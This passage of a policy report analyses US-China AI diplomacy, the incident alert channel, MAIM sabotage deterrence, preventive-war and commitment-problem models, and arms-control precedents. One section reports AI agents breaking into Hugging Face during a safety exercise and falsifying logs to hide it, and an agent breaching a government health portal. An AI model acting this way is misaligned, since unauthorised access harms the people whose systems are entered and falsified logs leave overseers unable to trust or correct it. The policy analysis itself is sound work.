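On September 20, 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American negotiators kept chip controls out of the proposal. Trump and Xi approved the idea at the White House that week. The two governments announced a channel for telling each other about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), but both names refer to talks about AI in general.

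Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) notes that the White House didn't say which agencies would run the channel or which kinds of incident would warrant using it. VOA asked several experts how it might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

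On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of decisions, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could help produce the evidence that Shulman wants both governments to see, especially if each side could repeat the other's experiments on its own models.

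The Shenzhen summit nine days later produced less. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Trump said the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

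The firmest result was the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said it also meant AI shouldn't act on its own in major military actions. This could prevent some terrible accidents, but it covers only a government deliberately handing decisions to a machine, not a system escaping from a company's laboratory.

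### What the break-ins of 2026 changed

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the breach. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA cites both incidents as examples of the risk the new channel is meant to address, and Triolo expects that one likely reason for using it will be an agent accessing websites without authorisation.

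The break-ins seem to have changed what American officials are willing to discuss. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. By September 2026, Bessent was raising uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups with Chinese officials, according to Arab 48. The timing and the choice of subject make it likely that the break-ins caused the change, though no document shows this. Chinese officials had been warning about loss of control for three years by then, so the break-ins can't explain why those warnings began.

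There is much less sign that either government now wants to slow down. The Straits Times reports that Trump approved the alert system in September but was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

This is a reasonable response from a government that expects AI to cause accidents but not extinction. A hotline is useful only after a disaster that people on both sides survive, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's computers. The incidents showed that current systems can break rules and conceal it, which a worried engineer would see as an early version of something much worse. But an official who hears that several hundred agents attacked a website before humans stopped them could just as easily conclude that humans can stop such agents.

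## What else a threatened ruler could do, and what would make him refrain

A ruler who does see the danger still has to respond to a rival who is pulling ahead. This report has so far mostly considered rushing and conceding, but he has other options, and rushing is rational only if it is better for him than all of them. In the earlier example, a ruler who valued conceding at only 0.2 and had a fairly careful rival could rationally accept an extinction risk of up to about 65%. If another option is worth 0.4 to him, that limit falls to about 31%.

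### The alternatives

The table gives rough judgements for a ruler whose rival has nuclear weapons.

| Option | Likely success | Risk of nuclear war | What it leaves him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the rival's technology | good while security is weak | low | a place near the front |
| Sabotage | good for a delay, poor for a permanent stop | moderate, higher if the attack is open | his present position, for a while |
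| A preventive strike | doubtful, since the rival can rebuild | high | possibly nothing |
| A slower, safer programme | good if leads fade, poor if they last | very low | parity later, or whatever the winner allows |
| A settlement | depends on whether both sides keep it | very low | whatever the rival honours |

Theft is probably the best of these options for a ruler who is months behind. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think that China could very likely steal an American model and so stay competitive even if its own industry couldn't keep up. States also rarely go to war over spying. But a successful theft brings the two sides level, and near ties were the most dangerous situation in several of the race models.

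The ruler loses little by slowing the programme if leads don't last. A Lawfare article adds a historical reason to expect that they won't: new weapons have spread quickly to other countries with the means to build them. But if the winner's lead would be permanent, going slowly is much the same as conceding.

### Stalin and the American bomb

Stalin used both espionage and a crash programme to build a bomb when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the device Soviet scientists tested on August 29, 1949 was nearly a copy of it. That summer the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

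In the meantime, Stalin took care not to start a war. He pulled his troops out of northern Iran in 1946. He blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, but his forces didn't shoot down the planes that supplied the city, and he lifted the blockade the following May. His bomb programme was reckless, and he was willing to sacrifice people for it, but he wasn't risking everybody. Workers at the plutonium plant in the Urals received enormous doses of radiation, and the plant dumped waste into a river that villagers drank from.

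Stalin could also be patient. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, none of them assembled, while the Red Army could probably have overrun much of western Europe. The American government didn't try to disarm him, although some people wanted it to. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

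Stalin lived with the American nuclear monopoly for four years, which is good evidence that a brutal and ideological ruler can tolerate a frightening gap for that long. But he had reason to expect that he would catch up, and the American bombs couldn't help design better bombs, as advanced AI might help design better AI. He might have behaved differently if his scientists had told him in 1946 that the American lead would become permanent within a year.

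### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to create stability. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. If one state makes a bid for dominance, its rivals spy on the project, then interfere with it secretly, then launch open cyberattacks on it. As a last resort, they bomb the state's data centres or threaten something else it values. Because each state expects this response, none makes the bid.

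Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in roughly this position. The largest data centres are easy to find, and burying one would take years and be very expensive. To make the standoff more stable, they propose that governments discuss in advance which projects would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. They intend the standoff to allow time for better arrangements, not to last for decades.

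Sabotage can appeal to a threatened ruler because it may stop his rival's lead from growing without requiring him to build anything dangerous. But if his rival can sabotage him too, his own gamble becomes less promising. Suppose his rival's ability to disrupt his project cuts his chance of winning from 50% to 15%. A ruler who would have accepted a 65% risk of extinction should now accept no more than about 19%.

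Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually, so a country could advance in steps that each seem too small to fight over. It might also hide the work, or rebuild elsewhere after an attack. Sabotage could also provoke retaliation. In 2018, the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders know this, the threat won't restrain them.

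Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a different objection in a 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. The 19% limit assumed that a failed bid would leave the ruler worse off than conceding. If sabotage leaves him no worse off than conceding, the limit rises to about 41%.

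Hendrycks and Khoja answered both sets of critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They say the comparison with nuclear retaliation is misleading, because MAIM aims to stop a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, and nobody has to prove who carried out an attack. They also say a deterrent can work without an exact threshold, and note that no rival has tested how large an attack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. They reply to Rehman and his co-authors that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that refusing inspections would reveal its intentions.

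The reply about secrecy is only partly convincing. An anonymous attack can delay a project, but it's a poor way to send a warning, and the victim may blame the wrong country. The proposed red line is also less clear than it sounds. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at a fully automated intelligence recursion, but a company that automates its laboratory gradually may not cross that line on any particular day. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months or years.

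MAIM probably works best against rulers who have a lot to lose. Its proponents say it requires rational opponents, which is why they would keep advanced chips away from rogue regimes. But a ruler who expects to be shot if he falls behind may be rational and still ignore the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

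### Striking first

Before ordering a preventive strike, a ruler would have to believe that AI will soon make his rival far stronger, that the rival will use this strength against him, that an attack would set the rival's project back by a useful amount, and that he would survive the response. Doubt about any one of these would give him a reason to wait.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of such variables and applies it to AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarises the paper as finding that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Warning a ruler how much power AI could bring might make him more careful with his own project, but it could also persuade him to bomb somebody else's.

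Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette and Demelash, say it's hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. The United States has held back before, letting China test a bomb in 1964 after seriously considering crippling its nuclear programme, even though China couldn't have hit back with nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept the danger of war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into war more easily if both sides were racing.

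Katzke and Futerman are more worried. A ruler might expect to keep an attack limited, especially if he used only conventional weapons or cyberattacks, because neither side would want a nuclear war. They point out that having this milder option could make an attack more likely.

### Why a promise may not be enough

War usually leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made beforehand. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the commitment problem as one reason they don't make it: the side that is growing stronger can't bind itself to honour the deal later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops this idea, showing that bargains break down when power shifts by a lot in a short time.

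Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year for ten years. The ruler of one has an even chance of winning a war this year, and the winner would get all 10. Each side loses 1 by fighting, whoever wins, so war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to him and the same to his rival. If they split the prize equally without fighting, each gets 5.

Next year, however, the rival will have superintelligence and the ruler will have no chance of winning. Nothing will then stop the rival from cutting the ruler's share to zero. If the ruler expects this, the equal split is worth only this year's 0.5 to him. Even if the rival gave him all of this year's prize, he would get 1, much less than the 4 he expects from war. So he fights, although both would have preferred a deal that lasted.

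Now suppose the ruler's chance of winning falls only from 50% to 45%. This slower decline never leaves him helpless. Next year a war would still be worth 0.45 × 9 − 1 = 3.05 to him, so the rival would have to keep giving him at least that much. If the rival also gives him 0.95 this year, his total comes to 4, so the rival can keep the peace by giving him slightly more.

In a nuclear war, each side would lose much more than 1. If each lost 5, war would be worth nothing to the ruler even now, and he would accept the equal split even though he expected the rival to break it. The prospect of such losses is the main reason a preventive strike is unlikely between nuclear powers. It does less to prevent an extinction gamble, because rushing an AI project isn't an attack and may not provoke one. A ruler who doesn't bomb his rival because he fears retaliation may try to win the AI race instead.

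Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China non-interference and shared benefits once an American victory was certain has this problem. A ruler would have little reason to trust such a promise from a state that could soon break it without consequences, and he would also have to trust every future president.

Suppose he values life at 0.7 if the winner keeps its promise and at 0.05 if it doesn't. If he thinks both outcomes are equally likely, his L is about 0.38, and with the figures used so far he should accept an extinction risk of up to about 35%. He stops gambling altogether only when he is about 81% sure that the winner will keep its word.

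The timing of the offer is also a problem. Once America is certain to win, the ruler has little reason to gamble, so he may accept even an offer he doesn't believe. The dangerous period comes earlier, while he still has a chance of winning and nobody has offered him anything. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China wouldn't launch a preventive war during this period. He also assumes that Washington would care enough about safety to use its victory to make AI safer.

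### What happened to Gaddafi

In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The Americans flew the nuclear equipment to Tennessee. Western oil companies came back, and Washington restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

An uprising began in Libya in February 2011. When Gaddafi's forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO began bombing. In October, NATO aircraft hit a convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing, and rebels caught and killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry had already said in March that the disarmament deal was a way to trick Libya into giving up its defences before attacking it.

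That isn't quite fair, because nobody seems to have been planning in 2003 to attack Gaddafi later, and the Western governments hadn't promised to stand aside while he crushed a revolt. His nuclear programme was far from producing a bomb, so keeping it might have brought him sanctions or an earlier attack instead of safety. Giving it up brought him more than seven years of better relations with those governments.

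Gaddafi's case still makes it harder to reassure a dictator. The leaders who had made the deal with him were out of office by 2011, and their successors faced an emergency that the deal didn't cover. A ruler could believe the winner's promises were sincere and still fear that his own people will one day rebel, and that foreigners who could easily help them will want to.

### Making it safer to concede

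Because the winner's promises are hard to believe, the most useful concessions are those it can't easily take back. If the winner shares benefits by giving a country the recipe for a cancer drug, the country can keep making the drug whatever happens. But if the winner only lets the country use AI that runs on American servers, it can switch the service off during the next dispute, and the country may end up more dependent than before.

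Security guarantees work better if the ruler controls them himself. A nuclear arsenal that survives the race protects him better than a signed promise, because it makes attacking him dangerous even for a state that no longer wants to keep its word. A frontrunner could therefore reduce what he stands to lose by agreeing not to build systems that would threaten his arsenal, such as a missile defence that could stop every warhead. The frontrunner would then give up part of what advocates of racing hope to win.

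A ruler can build resilience on his own, without trusting his rivals. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient instead of joining an all-out race. They draw on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable, presumably including missile submarines that no first strike could be sure of finding. The same idea should apply to the side that is behind. If a ruler can make his power grid, missiles and police computers hard to attack, he has less to lose by coming second. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

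The frontrunner can also make conceding safer by running its own project more carefully, as in the earlier comparison of reckless and careful rivals, but this only helps if the ruler can tell that the project is being run more carefully.

### When rivals will pace themselves

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when rivals who care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

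Their model has two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the level of safety knowledge. Above that level, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the risk tends to grow with the gap. If capability is already above that level, pausing doesn't end the danger until safety knowledge catches up.

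Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB), where α > β > 0.

A firm therefore gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but if they advance together, both earn more. Suppose that when both race, profits grow by 10% a year, so α − β = 0.1. Safety advances at half the maximum speed, so g = 0.5. Suppose too that the risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the safety level. Two firms that are level at the safety line would then both be better off keeping pace with safety, rather than racing forever, if the annual risk is above

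(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%.

Two firms may not slow down even if both would be better off doing so. If only one slows down, the more capable system advances just as fast as before, so the careful firm loses money without making anyone safer. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and slowing down is the only one when the risk is high. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

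In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races to catch up. The leader goes a certain distance beyond the safety level, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. This looks like the earlier result in which the laggard races alone, but the laggard's racing does no harm here because only the leader's system can cause a disaster in this model. In reality, a laggard that cuts corners may have the more dangerous system even if it's less capable.

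Faster safety research, a higher risk of disaster and greater patience all make pacing easier to sustain. A threatened ruler could struggle to be patient, since someone who expects a coup next spring won't care much about profits in the following decade. And if the risk rises in proportion to how far development is ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances at almost the maximum speed.

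AI companies usually have better systems in their laboratories than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, during which they bring neither profit nor danger. Suppose two rivals have agreed to advance at half speed, and one secretly races. If its work stays hidden for three months, it gains a lead equal to six weeks of progress at full speed before the other can respond, and if the work stays hidden for a year, the lead is six months. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting because the cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival starts racing too.

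For a ruler who thinks a few months could decide everything, that is a strong argument for letting inspectors into laboratories as well as testing released products. The model probably understates the danger of hidden work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so during a safety exercise.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Rulers should in some ways be easier to restrain than the firms in the model, which lose only money in a disaster. But the model doesn't include the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage. A firm that falls behind earns less but is never destroyed, and a ruler who expects defeat to destroy him has a much stronger reason to cheat.

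### Treaties between enemies

American and Soviet leaders considered each other's systems evil, but they still made arms control agreements that worked. Under a 1987 treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and posted inspectors outside each other's factories. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is closer to what an AI agreement would need. Each side agreed to leave itself largely undefended against the other's missiles, so neither had to fear that the other would soon be invulnerable. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat it as a model for keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage.

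Also in 1972, the two countries signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but it had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat. A Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted what had happened only in 1992.

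The Soviet government cheated on the missile treaty as well, by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty didn't allow one. American satellites spotted it in 1983. Moscow admitted the violation six years later and agreed to take the radar down. Soviet leaders evidently kept the missile treaty better than the one on germ weapons because a radar was much harder to hide than a laboratory, not because they were more honest about missiles.

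AI has something in common with both. Data centres are large and hot, and Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, a kind of difference that has helped verification succeed in the past. But inspectors can't see from the outside what a data centre is computing. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually allow people to build superintelligence with widely available hardware. If so, inspections can delay a race but not prevent it indefinitely.

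Imperfect inspections can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a ruler values keeping an agreement at 0.6, cheating undetected at 0.8 even after allowing for the risk of extinction, and cheating but getting caught at 0.2. He should keep the agreement if he thinks his chance of getting caught is more than one in three. If he values the agreement at only 0.3, that chance has to be above 83%. Better terms can therefore make up for weaker inspections.

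The biggest difference from the Cold War is how much a country could gain by cheating. The United States got through 20 years of Soviet cheating on germ weapons without much harm because those weapons, though horrifying, didn't remove its ability to destroy the Soviet Union. Cheating on superintelligence could be fatal to the United States within a year.

Two plans from 2026 suggest different ways to enforce limits: *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen and colleagues for the AI Futures Project, and *A Global Convention to Govern the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill. Rendall and colleagues list both among calls for restrictions on superintelligence or a moratorium. Fudenberg and Koh say that the AI Futures Project and Hendrycks and colleagues both rely on threats to a rival's data centres to sustain cooperation between America and China. Such threats ease the commitment problem,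 because a ruler who can still damage the winner doesn't have to trust it. They stop working once one side can protect its data centres.

A global convention, as MacAskill's title suggests, would involve other countries. That could help a threatened ruler if some of them controlled supplies the frontrunner needed, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. They could withhold those supplies if the frontrunner broke its promises, which would be less frightening than bombing. But more governments would have to agree, and a frontrunner with superintelligence might soon stop needing their help.

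Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium based on goodwill would work. Armies want the capabilities it would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of secretly developing them. Talks between Washington and Beijing have so far produced a way to report accidents, but no verified limits.

### The case against buying him off

Hawks can reasonably object that if a ruler gets better terms because he might otherwise destroy the world, every ruler has a reason to look as if he might. They can point to North Korea. In 1994, the United States promised it fuel oil and two nuclear reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme. North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium as well. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb four years later. Wildeford and Delaney note that American politicians might also refuse a sensible settlement with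 China because their opponents would call it giving in to blackmail.

The hawks think the safest course is for the democracies to get so far ahead that nobody else is tempted to compete. Rendall and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it, for example by spending extra months on safety at the most dangerous stage. The earlier arithmetic gives the hawks some support, since a ruler with only a 10% chance of winning had nothing to gain from a bid.

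Building a large lead is dangerous because, while it grows, the ruler still has a real chance of winning and can see that he is losing it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that satellites would spot an American project to be the first to build superintelligence, and that China wouldn't wait for it to succeed. A large lead also makes the world safer only if the country ahead uses some of it to work on safety. Trump's reluctance to add safeguards, for fear of losing the lead, isn't encouraging.

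The North Korean deal also worked better than hawks sometimes suggest. North Korea cheated on the part that nobody was checking, but inspectors watched its plutonium plant for eight years, and it restarted the plant only after the deal had collapsed.

A frontrunner can avoid rewarding threats by offering the same terms to every country that accepts inspections, whether or not it has threatened anyone. But a ruler who has already begun to rush will have no reason to stop if the frontrunner refuses to deal with him.
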